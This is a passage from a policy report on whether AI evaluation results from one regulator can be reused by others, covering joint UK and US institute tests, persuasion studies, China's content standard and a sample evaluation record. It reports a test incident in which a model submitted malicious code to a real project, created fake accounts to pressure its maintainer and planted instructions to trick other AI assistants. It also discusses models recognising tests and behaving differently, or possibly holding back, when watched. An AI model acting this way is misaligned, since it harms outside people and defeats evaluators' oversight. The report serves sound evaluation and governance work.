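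The public saw the results only after the models were released, four weeks later for Sonnet and 13 days later for o1. Anthropic cited the joint test of Sonnet in its *Claude 3 Model Card October Addendum*. OpenAI mentioned the joint test of o1 in that model's system card but noted that the results were "not included in this report", so a regulator could not have learned from the card what the two governments had found.

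### Cooperation in 2026

The institutes still work together, and in July 2026 they assessed Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI. Moonshot had released the model a week earlier and planned to let anyone download the weights within days. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) presents one set of results under both names, whereas the 2024 reports kept each institute's tests separate.

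In a simulated attack against a company network, Kimi K3 completed an average of 17 of 32 steps, compared with 28.5 for the most capable American models. It finished the whole attack in one of ten attempts, although the network had no active defenders. Its safeguards did not block these attempts. The institutes ran fewer tests than usual because of how the model was hosted.

For comparison, the institutes used versions of American models with the safeguards turned off, which ordinary customers cannot buy. American developers were therefore still giving at least one of the institutes special access in 2026. This access is voluntary. The American institute signed its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024. UK AISI lists a research agreement with Google DeepMind from December 2025 and a partnership with Microsoft from May 2026. UK AISI has also tested unreleased models without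 the American institute. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes its testing of one of these, an early version of Claude Opus 4.5.

Neither institute's findings have automatic legal effect under the EU's Code or the American state laws, though the AI Office could weigh them as evidence.

### The test of Claude Mythos 5

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 a hacking exercise in which it had to retrieve a piece of data from a simulated network. The institute had left the internet connection on and Anthropic's cybersecurity safeguards off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions outside the exercise that affected real people and organisations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

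In the worst case, it submitted malicious code to a real open-source project. It then created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer to accept it, and planted instructions meant to trick other AI coding assistants. The maintainer refused the code, and the institute found no resulting harm. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute's security team had noticed unusual data leaving its systems on 28 July. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol also took unsanctioned actions during the tests.

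Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) reported that when the institute disclosed the incident in August, it did not yet know how far the model had believed it was in a fictional scenario. UK AISI and Anthropic then analysed the same transcripts and published separate accounts on 23 October.

In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, the British researchers (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tried to find out what information would have stopped the attack. On long tasks, the testing software periodically replaces the record of a model's work with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of evidence, such as statements that the maintainer was a real person unconnected with the exercise. They then let the model continue with simulated tools. In separate runs,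 they asked it directly whether an attack would be allowed and whether it would hurt anyone.

After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that the attack would harm a real person and was out of bounds, but it attacked in every run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it attacked in 3 of 25 runs. Five other models from Anthropic and OpenAI also often attacked in situations where they had said an attack would cause real harm.

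Mythos 5 often justified itself by claiming that the maintainer was simulated. For example, it found an instruction file for AI coding assistants in the project and inferred that the maintainer was an AI, although human programmers keep such files too. Järviniemi and colleagues think this supports the hypothesis of "motivated reasoning", in which the model settles on a convenient conclusion instead of weighing the evidence properly.

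XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and UK AISI both found Mythos 5 the most aggressive of the models they tested, but disagreed on whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they realised they were being evaluated. Claude Opus 5.5 never attacked in UK AISI's replays of the incident, but the institute thought such awareness might explain part of the improvement.

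It is hard to tell from transcripts whether a model behaved well because of its training or because it recognised the test. Unlike UK AISI, Anthropic knows how it trained the models, but it also has a commercial interest in the more flattering explanation. A regulator that received only one of the two analyses would probably not realise how uncertain the explanation was.

### What the incident shows about the released product

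The July result is a poor guide to how often an ordinary Fable 5 customer would see such an attack, because that version's safeguards would probably have blocked much of the hacking. UK AISI said the test did not reflect the commercial use of Mythos 5 either, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*. Invited organisations use Mythos 5 mainly for defensive security work.

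The result is more informative about the underlying model's tendencies. A cybersecurity classifier might stop an attack on a software project, but it might not detect a model rationalizing its way into breaking some other rule during a long office task. The test did not measure how common that is, so an authority worried about it would need further tests that don't involve hacking.

The open internet connection made the test realistic and dangerous. UK AISI no longer leaves it on by default, and for its follow-up work built 100 simulated scenarios in which no real person could be harmed. This is the responsible choice, but simulations are easier for a model to recognise.

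### When a model recognises the test

OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra noticed the simulation so often that Järviniemi and colleagues excluded the model from their replays of the July incident. Models can also learn who is testing them. In April 2026, UK AISI reported that an open-source agent in one of its sandboxes, or isolated test environments, had worked out the institute's name and a human operator's identity, despite measures to prevent this.

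An illustrative calculation shows how much this weakens a reassuring result. Suppose there is a 20% chance that a model has a tendency to attack outsiders, and that a test exposes the tendency 80% of the time if the model does not recognise the test. A model without the tendency always passes. After a clean result, the chance that the model has the tendency falls to

(0.2 × 0.2) / (0.2 × 0.2 + 0.8) ≈ 0.05,

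or 5%. Now suppose the model recognises the test 75% of the time and always behaves well when it does. A model with the tendency would then pass 80% of the time (0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2), and after a clean result the chance that it has the tendency is

(0.2 × 0.8) / (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8) ≈ 0.17.

If the AI Office, California and South Korea all relied on this result, each might believe the risk was 5% when it was 17%, only slightly below the 20% the authority started with.

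Bad behaviour in a simulation is stronger evidence than good behaviour. Mythos 5 described real people as simulated and attacked them, so even a model that attacks only when it thinks nobody will be hurt could harm real people. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore recommend taking bad behaviour seriously even when the model says it is in a simulation. By that standard, UK AISI's September finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked outsiders in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models is still worrying.

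An authority that reuses a test result showing no problems should at least ask how often the model mentioned being tested. UK AISI could check this because it had the models' full written reasoning, which a score alone does not include. The check is imperfect because a model may recognise a test without saying so in writing. Monitoring the model after release, when its tasks are real, would provide evidence that does not depend on the model mistaking a test for real use.

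### Obstacles to sharing results

Some of the most useful evidence is too sensitive to publish. UK AISI withheld its biology findings on both models in 2024, so other countries could read only the American multiple-choice results. UK AISI gave no reason, but a government may classify detailed findings about biological weapons. It might share them with an ally that has the right security clearances but not with a regulator such as California's Attorney General.

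Secrecy also protects the tests. UK AISI wrote 32 of its 47 hacking tasks privately, partly to keep them out of models' training data. If it gave the tasks to every authority that wanted to check its scores, the tasks would be more likely to leak, and later models might reproduce answers from their training data instead of solving the tasks.

Transcripts can contain a developer's trade secrets and information about real people. For the July incident, UK AISI and Anthropic let a small group of researchers on each side read the full transcripts and gave a larger group redacted copies. UK AISI is also sharing the transcripts with METR for an independent review. In a separate investigation of other hacking incidents, Anthropic agreed to let its employees give METR confidential information, initially for eight weeks. Outsiders can therefore get close access, but the parties had to negotiate each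 of these arrangements.

The terms can also affect what outsiders publish. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), written for METR, discloses that Anthropic had the right to veto or redact it. Anthropic made no redactions, and the reviewers did not change their conclusions. Other authorities can reuse a review like this with more confidence because it states the restrictions. If Anthropic had vetoed it, they might never have known about it.

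Access is a further weakness, because a developer can legally refuse to let an institute test its models. Governments can also interfere. The US government reportedly asked developers to stop giving unreleased models to Britain, then reversed its position. To comply with the EU's Code, developers must allow some outside access, but the results don't have to go to the British or American government.

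The institutes advise and do research. UK AISI is part of Britain's technology ministry and cannot order a company to delay a release. This probably makes developers more willing to cooperate, since a bad result does not lead directly to a fine. If regulators began to rely on the institutes' findings, developers might be more cautious about what they shared.

### Whether a second test is worth the trouble

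Each tester needs a special version of the model, technical help and someone at the company to discuss the findings, usually in the busy weeks before a release. If one government's test can replace another's, developers avoid repeating this work and evaluators save time. In 2024, both institutes had to work around o1's trouble with tools, and one of them could have made the workarounds for both.

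The case for separate tests is that they find different things. o1 showed strength in cryptography on the American challenges, but showed no sign of being a better hacker than Sonnet on the British tasks. The two analyses of the July incident reached different conclusions about why newer models had improved. However, the second test of Sonnet's safeguards mostly confirmed the first, because both institutes broke through them easily. Nobody could have known beforehand which second tests would be worth the effort.

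The institutes could save much of the cost by sharing access, software repairs and a record of the exact version tested, while each still chose its own tasks. The shared parts would need careful checking, because a faulty repair would lower the model's scores in both institutes' tests. The joint result on Kimi K3 was quick and consistent, but it gave other governments a single finding endorsed by both institutes, which is weaker evidence than two separate findings that agree.

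## Harms that only some regimes test for

The British and American governments both considered hacking worth testing, though their institutes used different tests. Other harms are on only some authorities' lists, and repeating a test will not reveal a harm it doesn't cover. For example, the EU's Code covers political manipulation, but the American state laws do not. China tests for political content that neither Europe nor the United States asks developers to suppress.

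### Manipulation under the Code and SB 53

The *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* defines harmful manipulation as the strategic distortion of people's behaviour or beliefs, aimed at large populations or at people who make high-stakes decisions. The means can be persuasion, deception or personalised targeting. The Code emphasises long conversations and influence that people cannot reasonably detect. The definition would cover a foreign government using thousands of chatbots to talk people out of voting.

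The same campaign would probably fall outside California's SB 53, because the law defines catastrophic risk by deaths, injuries or property damage, and a manipulated election may cause none of these. The New York and Illinois laws have the same gap.

A developer could therefore meet its disclosure duty in all three states without testing persuasion. Its framework and transparency report could be complete and truthful without mentioning manipulation, so a reader could not tell from them whether the model was unpersuasive or nobody had checked.

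If the developer has signed the Code, it must also assess manipulation for the AI Office. But the Code requires a public summary only where necessary, so Californians might never see the result. The developer could voluntarily include a persuasion test in its Californian framework, but it would risk a penalty if it skipped the test.

### AI against expert persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared AI models with human persuaders in four experiments with 6,923 participants. UK AISI supported the work. In three of the experiments, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a person or AI model arguing for it, and then rated their agreement again. The researchers did not tell them which kind of partner they had. A control group chatted with an AI model about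 a non-political topic.

The AI models raised agreement by about 13 points more than the control conversation did. The table shows how the human persuaders compared.

| Human persuaders | Rise in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 132 ordinary online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 19 professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 87 top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
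| 56 elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters chose the topics and spent about eight paid hours on research, but the AI beat them. Most later practised against it and returned, and they still finished about four points behind.

The AI lost its lead only when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater. It normally replied with about 294 words in less than a second, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. Slowing the AI cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the groups, the total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims, and participants mostly couldn't tell which claims were false.

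In the fourth experiment, participants could give some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. The AI increased the average gift by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for canvassers who had worked for a firm that raised money for the charity.

Most of the effect on opinions had faded when the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to a statistically insignificant 0.4. The researchers could no longer detect any effect on donations.

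### Eight weeks with a biased chatbot

A field experiment later in the year points to a much smaller risk. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that secretly argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the subject came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot, and the third did the same and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

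Eight weeks of secret persuasion moved attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations, or about 1 percentage point on a yes-or-no question about the policy. A single openly persuasive conversation moved them by 0.36 standard deviations, or 21 points. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force users into that kind of conversation.

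The two studies are compatible. Both found that an AI model can change many people's minds when they sit down to discuss an issue with it. They support different estimates of risk because the total effect also depends on how many people have such a conversation. As a rough guide,

people persuaded ≈ population × share reached × average shift.

Suppose, for illustration, that a country has 10 million voters. A campaign that drew 2% of them into an open conversation would persuade

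10,000,000 × 0.02 × 0.21 = 42,000 people.

Someone who secretly biased a chatbot that 40% of voters used would persuade

10,000,000 × 0.40 × 0.01 = 40,000 people.

The two threats have nearly the same totals, but any well-funded campaign could attempt the first, while the second requires control of a popular chatbot. Open persuasion also matters more just before the vote, because most of its effect fades within months. Neither study shows the effect of repeated openly persuasive conversations.

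Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that these laboratory results have not carried over to the real world. That is a good reason to doubt the most alarming forecasts. But a one-point shift would be hard to spot in an election result. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite reports that political campaigns and covert influence operations already use AI to hold text conversations with the public.

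A developer that based its risk estimate under the Code only on the first study might put its model in a high risk tier, while one that used only the second might decide that manipulation was a minor problem. The Code's glossary suggests that evaluators show external validity by recording how a test differs from real conditions. For persuasion, the most important difference is how people end up in the conversation.

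### Why one persuasion test cannot stand for another

A regulator that wanted a persuasion test would still have to specify what it should measure. In *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, Simon (2026) distinguishes persuasion, which gives people reasons they can inspect and reject, from manipulation, which deceives them. The Code's definition includes both, but a model that persuades people with sound evidence seems less worrying than one that lies to them.

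Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026), in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, came closer to testing deception. They instructed AI models to argue for or against conspiracy theories with 3,996 Americans who were unsure about them. The models could substantially raise or lower participants' belief. Telling the models to use only accurate information made them much worse at promoting the theories, and GPT-5.2 almost entirely refused to promote them. The experiment therefore measured safeguards as well as ability, and a developer that reported only the refusals would omit what the model could do if someone bypassed its safeguards.

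The outcome a persuasion test measures also matters. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) examined whether an AI model's effect on attitudes predicts its effect on behaviour. Hackenburg and colleagues cite it as evidence that the two effects can be uncorrelated. A model that does poorly on a test of changing opinions might still be good at getting people to sign petitions or give money.

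Results from one developer's models cannot safely be applied to another's either. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026), in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models*, tested seven models in two survey experiments with 19,145 participants. The models were more persuasive than standard campaign advertisements. Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive and xAI's Grok was the least.

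None of these experiments tested people who make high-stakes decisions, the Code's other target. A developer would need separate evidence about whether its model could mislead a minister or a central banker.

### China's content standard

China's main safety test for chatbots covers very different harms. In February 2024, TC260, the national cybersecurity standards committee, issued a technical document, *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*. The committee then developed it into a national standard, GB/T 45654-2025, which took effect in November 2025. The Chinese developers DeepSeek, Alibaba and Baidu helped draft the standard.

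*Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), from the State Administration for Market Regulation and the Standardization Administration of China, lists 31 risks in five groups. The standard is mainly for services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people, and it supports the government's system for registering them.

| Group | Number of risks | Examples |
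|---|---|---|
| Violations of socialist core values | 8 | Inciting subversion of state power, harming the national image, separatism, terrorism, pornography |
| Discrimination | 9 | Ethnicity, belief, gender, age, regional origin, health |
| Commercial violations | 5 | Infringing intellectual property, revealing trade secrets |
| Violations of other people's rights | 7 | Defamation, invasion of privacy, harm to physical or mental health |
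| Failures in sensitive services | 2 | Seriously inaccurate or unhelpful answers in fields such as medicine or finance |

The standard's reference method uses three question banks. The largest has at least 2,000 questions and covers all 31 risks, with at least 50 questions on each political or discrimination risk and at least 20 on each of the others. The second has at least 500 questions that the model should refuse. The third has at least 500 that it should answer, including questions about China's political system, history and heroic martyrs. The provider must update the banks at least monthly and cover every language the service supports.

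An assessor takes at least 1,000 questions from the largest bank and has people check the model's answers. At least 90% of the answers must contain none of the 31 risks. The assessor also checks a sample with keywords or a classifier, and the same pass mark applies. The assessor then takes at least 300 questions from each of the other banks. The model must refuse at least 95% of the questions it should refuse and no more than 5% of those it should answer, so a developer cannot pass by making its model refuse every question about politics.

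Translators at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology doubt that China can enforce the stricter parts of the standard, given how fiercely its AI companies compete. But the standard's tests are unusually specific.

### Why neither side's test can replace the other's

A Western developer could not use results from SecureBio's virology test or a British hacking test to meet the Chinese standard, because neither test includes questions about separatism or the national image. Adding those questions would not be enough, because graders in different countries would also disagree about the right answers. For example, graders in Beijing might fail a balanced essay on whether a region should become independent, even if graders in Brussels considered it a good answer.

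A refusal could count in a model's favour under one regime and against it under the other. Under the Code, developers are to consider risks to freedom of expression and information. A model that refused to discuss criticism of a government might therefore do well on a Chinese list of forbidden questions but give the AI Office reason for concern.

A pass in China is also not evidence that a model is safe from misuse for weapons or hacking. Neither has its own category among the standard's 31 risks. A question about making a bomb could come under terrorism or illegal content, but the standard does not require the assessor to find out how much expert help the model can give. It grades answers to questions, whereas a serious hacking test has the model attack a simulated network with suitable tools. A regulator could not have learned from a pass how far the Chinese model Kimi K3 could get in UK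 AISI and CAISI's simulated attack.

The pass mark is also wrong for these risks because it allows occasional failures. An occasional insult from a customer service chatbot may be tolerable, but a model that gave usable instructions for a biological weapon in one conversation out of ten would be unsafe even if the other nine were harmless.

Chinese researchers do take such risks seriously. The World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), written by a largely Chinese group, recommends testing for dangerous capabilities before deployment when the consequences could be widespread and hard to reverse. It also calls for coordinated safety evaluations that produce comparable evidence. China and the West might therefore find it easier to share a biology test than a test of political content.

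### The Code's wider list

Some harms in the Chinese standard also appear in the Code, though not among the four risks that every signatory must assess. When a signatory looks for other systemic risks, it must draw on a longer list of examples that includes discrimination, loss of privacy, damage to public mental health, threats to democratic processes, child sexual abuse material and intimate images made without consent.

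The signatory has to consider these examples but does not have to test for all of them. It must fully assess a risk only if it concludes that the risk is systemic. To count as systemic, a risk must be specific to the abilities of the most advanced models, have a significant impact on the EU market, and be able to spread at scale.

The requirement that a risk be specific to advanced models could exclude some serious harms. A small, old model can discriminate against job applicants, and a basic image generator can produce abuse material, so a developer could argue that neither harm is specific to its most advanced model. Other EU laws may still apply, but the developer's Model Report might contain no test results for either harm. An authority that then used the report as a general certificate of safety would be relying on it for harms the developer had not assessed.

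The Chinese results could fill a small part of this gap. A European regulator might learn something from 50 well-written questions about gender discrimination, especially if it could read the answers. It would still have to add its own questions, because the Chinese list omits some characteristics that EU law protects, such as sexual orientation.

### Three ways a reused result can hide harm

The most obvious problem is that the first authority's list may not include the risk. A reader of a Californian report without a persuasion test, or a Chinese pass without a weapons test, could mistake the gap for a good result. Evaluators can fix this fairly easily by listing the harms they did not test for.

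A test can also cover the right risk but leave out some of the people it affects. The participants in the persuasion contests were English-speaking adults who volunteered for paid online studies, and most of them discussed British policies. Hackenburg and colleagues found that the AI's advantage was statistically significant in 45 of the 49 subgroups they examined, which suggests that the finding applies widely among adults like these. The studies provide little evidence about children, or about people who would never agree to such a conversation. Testing in only one language leaves a similar gap, since a model's safeguards may be weaker in Japanese than in English.

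Including everyone in proportion to their numbers does not always solve this. Suppose a test has 1,000 participants, 20 of them from a small minority, and the model seriously misleads 10% of people in that minority. The chance that the test finds no such case among the 20 is

0.9²⁰ ≈ 0.12,

or 12%. Even if it finds one or two, they will hardly change the overall average. An authority that is responsible for that minority would need a larger sample of its members.

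Finally, meeting the first authority's pass mark may not show what the second authority wants to know. China's 90% mark applies to an average over many risks. Suppose a provider's main bank has exactly 2,000 questions, with the minimum of 20 on each of the seven violations of other people's rights. A model could fail all 140 of those questions, which make up 7% of the bank, and still score about 93% if it answered everything else acceptably. The refusal test might not reveal these failures either, because its questions need to cover only the political and discrimination risks.

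A model could pass an evaluation overall but fail every question about privacy. A privacy regulator would learn this from separate scores for each risk but not from the overall verdict, so the scores are much more useful to a second authority.

### Whether a shared core would free resources for local tests

Supporters of reuse can reasonably reply that authorities could share the tests they all need and spend the money saved on harms that matter locally. The single audit for medical devices already combines a common core with national additions. The Code also acknowledges that sharing evaluation methods and infrastructure is efficient.

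Sharing core tests could give authorities much more time for local ones. Suppose five authorities each have ten staff-weeks to evaluate a model, and each spends eight on the same core tests and two on local tests. If they ran the core tests once and split the work equally, each would spend 1.6 staff-weeks on them and have 8.4 left for local tests, more than four times as much as before.

But this happens only if the authorities keep their budgets. If finance ministries treat the shared core as a reason to cut 6.4 weeks from each budget, local testing stays at two weeks. When developers pay for the tests, they keep the savings and have little reason to spend them on a persuasion study that no law requires. An authority that wants the local tests would have to fund them or have the power to require them.

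Countries would also need to train or hire people who can test for these harms, and give them access to the model. A virologist who no longer has to repeat a biology test cannot grade political answers in Telugu or run a field experiment on voters.

Some local tests also take too long to finish before a release. The experiment with the biased chatbot ran for eight weeks, while SecureBio had about three weeks with GPT-6.2 Astra. Hackenburg and colleagues needed another five to ten months to learn how much of the effect on opinions lasted. Regulators would have to rely on field studies of earlier models before a release and keep testing after it. They would also need the power to act on the results once millions of people were using the model.

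## Drafting a common standard for evaluations and evaluators

Before regulators can share a core set of tests, they have to agree on how to run and report them, and on who is competent to do the work. Several organisations have drafted rules that cover some of these questions. Most of the drafts are voluntary, and none is a complete standard for testing frontier models.

### Guidance on running a test

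The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a network of AI institutes, finished the most widely supported draft in July 2026. Its *Best Practice* document covers automated tests of language models, in which a program or another model scores the answers. It is for outside evaluators who use existing tests, so it doesn't explain how to build one. It also excludes the interpretation of results, red-teaming of safeguards, tests of agents and of models' tendencies, expert assessments, and human uplift studies. An evaluator could use it for the Virology Capabilities Test, but would need other guidance for much of the remaining evidence on a model like GPT-6.2 Astra.

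If an evaluator keeps adjusting a prompt until the score rises, the prompt may end up suiting only those questions. The network therefore recommends dividing the questions into three separate sets. The evaluator explores with two to five questions, tunes the prompt and settings on 70% to 80% of them, and keeps the last 20% to 30% unseen for the reported score. These percentages are only a rule of thumb. Holding questions back also makes the reported score less precise, since a score from a quarter of the questions has twice the standard error of a score from all of them.

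The network wants evaluators to use the same scoring rules and graders for every model they compare. Prompts and settings may differ if the aim is to find each model's best performance, because a prompt that works well for one model can work poorly for another. Evaluators should also keep full logs and record which company hosted the model. Some hosts compress a model or limit how much text it can take in, which can lower its score without anyone noticing.

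Much of this builds on NIST AI 800-2, a draft from the American standards agency. In *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, NIST invited comments on the draft until 31 March 2026, and the network's July document still cited the initial version. NIST's draft includes a section on analysing and reporting results. In a companion document, AI 800-3, NIST used data from 22 models to show that a more elaborate statistical method often measures the uncertainty in benchmark scores more precisely than the usual methods.

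Another NIST draft, AI 200-2, may work against a common standard. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as helping organisations design their own evaluations instead of relying on one-size-fits-all tests. That would suit a hospital choosing a chatbot for its patients, but if every authority designed its own evaluation, they would have fewer results to share.

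### What the network agreed and left open

After the San Diego meeting of December 2025, the network published eight areas of consensus. UK AISI lists repeatable methods and attention to different languages, along with several other practices. Before running a test, evaluators should decide its purpose and whether to measure the model's best or ordinary performance. They should check the quality of their results even when money is short, and describe each evaluation separately. They should also make their results robust, for example by including uncertainty estimates, and write headline findings that policymakers can understand.

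NIST (2026) called this consensus "preliminary". Its points are hard to object to, partly because none of them specifies how good a test must be before a regulator should rely on it.

Besides how much to disclose and how flexible a report template should be, the members left three questions open:

- whether an evaluation should start from a risk model, meaning an account of how the ability it measures could lead to real harm
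- what evaluators should do first when time and money are limited
- how to test a whole AI system, with its tools and safeguards, as well as the model inside it

By the time the network met in Seoul in July 2026, individual members had begun to publish recommendations on testing. According to UK AISI, the French institute recommends asking which decision a test will inform and what result would change that decision, then starting with lightweight tests to see whether there is anything to investigate further. Singapore's institute recommends building realistic test environments and measuring both the outcome and how the system reached it.

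Canada's institute dealt with disclosure. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* favours openness by default, with different levels of detail for the public, trusted bodies such as governments, and the developer. Evaluators would keep dangerous biology questions and working jailbreaks out of public reports, but explain how they built and checked the questions, perhaps with harmless invented examples. A regulator outside the trusted group would have to rely on that explanation.

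These papers give the views of the institutes that wrote them, and the other members have not promised to follow them.

### Standardising the method or the report

Authorities could require every evaluator to use the same tasks, elicitation and scoring. The scores would be directly comparable, but they would share any weakness in the method, and the tasks would soon become too easy or leak into training data. Alternatively, authorities could let evaluators choose their own tests but have them report the results under common headings. This would make unfamiliar tests easier for regulators to understand, but scores from different tests still wouldn't be directly comparable.

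*GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund and colleagues, 2024) proposes standardising more of the method. An EU task force of independent researchers would maintain standards aimed at internal validity, external validity, reproducibility and portability. Different organisations can easily run a portable evaluation on their own equipment, for example with software that lets them run somebody else's test.

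The EU's Code now requires the first three of these but does not list portability. RAND's *Preliminary suggestions for rigorous GPAI model evaluations* (2025) also concentrates on the first three. Portability matters for reuse, though, because a test that is reproducible in principle can still take another institute months to set up.

Paskov and colleagues also warn that rigid standards could do harm in such a fast-changing field. They would put the task force inside an existing EU body, either the Scientific Panel of independent experts or the Advisory Forum. The Forum's permanent members include CEN, a European standards organisation that has a cooperation agreement with the International Organization for Standardization (ISO). A European method could therefore spread beyond Europe, but in February 2026 the task force was still a proposal.

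The formal standards bodies have mostly avoided prescribing methods. In 2025, NIST proposed writing a "zero draft" that ISO and its partner organisation, the IEC, could use as the starting point for an international standard on testing AI. The draft would be a general framework without detailed methods, because the methods were changing too fast. *FMF Comments on NIST Outline of Draft TEVV Standard* (2025), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of leading developers, asked for an appendix on advanced general-purpose AI. An existing ISO/IEC specification on the quality of AI systems is similarly general. The AI Standards Hub quotes its explanation that exact metrics and thresholds vary with the system.

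Europe's standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, are writing more detailed standards through a joint committee, JTC 21. Christoph reported in February 2026 that special measures from October 2025 were meant to speed up the work, with publication due by late 2026. These standards are mainly for high-risk systems, such as software that sorts job applications. Even if they are published on time, they won't specify how OpenAI should test whether a frontier model could help with biological weapons.

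### Christoph's minimum contents

With so little agreement on methods, Christoph's proposal to standardise the report looks more achievable than standardising the methods themselves. His template would cover the model version, access, elicitation, statistics, hazards, the evaluators' credentials and the known limitations of the test. For red-teaming, the report would say who tested the model, for how long and under what constraints. Christoph wanted the AI Office to publish the template before its enforcement powers began in August 2026. He also wanted the network's members to agree on minimum contents at their next directors' meeting, which they could do without a mutual recognition agreement.

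Similar templates already exist. METR's *November 2025 Progress Report* (2025) describes STREAM, a standard for what companies should disclose to show that their evaluations are rigorous. At that time, STREAM focused on chemical and biological weapons. The American institute also has a template for evaluation reports.

The main objection is that a common form does not improve a weak test. A developer could fill in every box for a test made of fifty easy puzzles, and the completed form might look more convincing than a disorganised report on a much harder test. Canada's institute also warns that overly rigid reporting could encourage developers to game it. A good form would at least help an expert spot the easy puzzles quickly, though an official without that expertise might still miss them. That help is probably enough to justify the modest effort of filling in the form.

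There is no public sign that the AI Office has adopted a common template for evaluation results, though the European Commission has published one for reporting incidents. *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act*, from the research institute GovAI, says that developers keep considerable discretion over how they evaluate and document biological risks, and that their methods, baselines and reporting formats differ. The Office can ask for missing details case by case. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* says that the Office sent developers its first formal requests on 24 August 2026.

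### A sample evaluation record

The record below shows what a common report might contain. The model, the test and all the numbers are invented. The test uses agents, which the network's document does not cover, but many of the document's practices still apply.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Purpose | Estimate how much of an attack on a company's computers the model could carry out by itself |
| Model version | Model K, build of 2 November 2026, hosted by the developer without compression |
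| Safeguards | Main test with classifiers off; second test with the ordinary public safeguards on |
| Access | 15 working days; prompts, outputs and full written reasoning; no access to weights and no fine-tuning |
| Elicitation | 240 tasks: 4 for exploring, 176 for tuning the prompt and tools, 60 kept for the reported result |
| Tasks | 40 at apprentice level and 20 at expert level, all private, in simulated networks without defenders; five attempts each |
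| Main result | Solved at least once: 24 of 60 tasks (21 apprentice, 3 expert). Average success per attempt: 27% |
| Result with safeguards on | Solved at least once: 1 of 60 tasks. Nobody tried to jailbreak the model |
| Statistical uncertainty (95% intervals) | All tasks: 29% to 53%. Expert tasks: 5% to 36%. Safeguards on: 0.3% to 9% |
| Grader checks | A program confirmed each success. Staff read the successful transcripts and rejected two further tasks in which the agent had found a leftover solution file. In a sample of 40 failed attempts, 3 had a broken tool |
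| Signs of test awareness | The model mentioned being tested in 93 of 300 attempts in the main test (31%) |
| Languages | English only |
| Risks not covered | Attacks on defended networks, deception of employees, help to human hackers, and all risks other than hacking |
| Funding | The developer paid a fixed fee and could redact trade secrets but not results |
| Expiry | 31 May 2027, or earlier if the developer changes the weights, tools or safeguards, or if someone publishes a much better elicitation method |

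The uncertainty is large because the test has few tasks. In the Canadian institute's example, a model that answers 83 of 100 questions correctly has an interval of 74% to 89%. Model K's interval, based on 20 expert tasks, is more than twice as wide.

The expiry date is partly a guess, since nobody can know in November when someone will find a better elicitation method. But having a date forces the regulators to look at the result again. The other conditions cover events that could make the result unreliable sooner.

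### Two decisions from one record

Suppose regulators in two imaginary countries, Northland and Southland, receive this record. Northland's law bans the release of any model that can solve most expert-level hacking tasks with its safeguards off. To be cautious, the regulator requires the top of the 95% interval for the model's success rate to be below 50%. Model K solved 3 of the 20 expert tasks, and the top of its interval is 36%, so Northland allows the release until the record expires.

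Southland is more worried about unskilled criminals who attack small businesses. Under its law, if a model can solve more than 20% of all the tasks, the developer must show that the model's safeguards withstand attempts to bypass them. Model K is above that level, because even the bottom of its interval is 29%. It solved only one task with the safeguards on, but nobody tried to jailbreak it and all the tasks were in English. Southland therefore delays the release and asks for a safeguard test with jailbreaks in several languages.

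Both regulators accept the same numbers, and Southland orders only the missing jailbreak testing instead of repeating the main test. Supporters of reuse hope to avoid this kind of repetition. If the record had contained only "40%, passed", Northland could not have separated out the expert tasks, and Southland would not have known that nobody had tried a jailbreak.

Because Northland relies on a low score, it has more reason than Southland to worry about the signs of test awareness. If Model K held back when it recognised a test, it may be better at expert tasks than the record suggests. Southland already treats the model as dangerous without safeguards, so a higher score would not change its decision. Northland could ask for the transcripts of the expert tasks and check whether the model gave up suspiciously early.

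### What makes a tester independent

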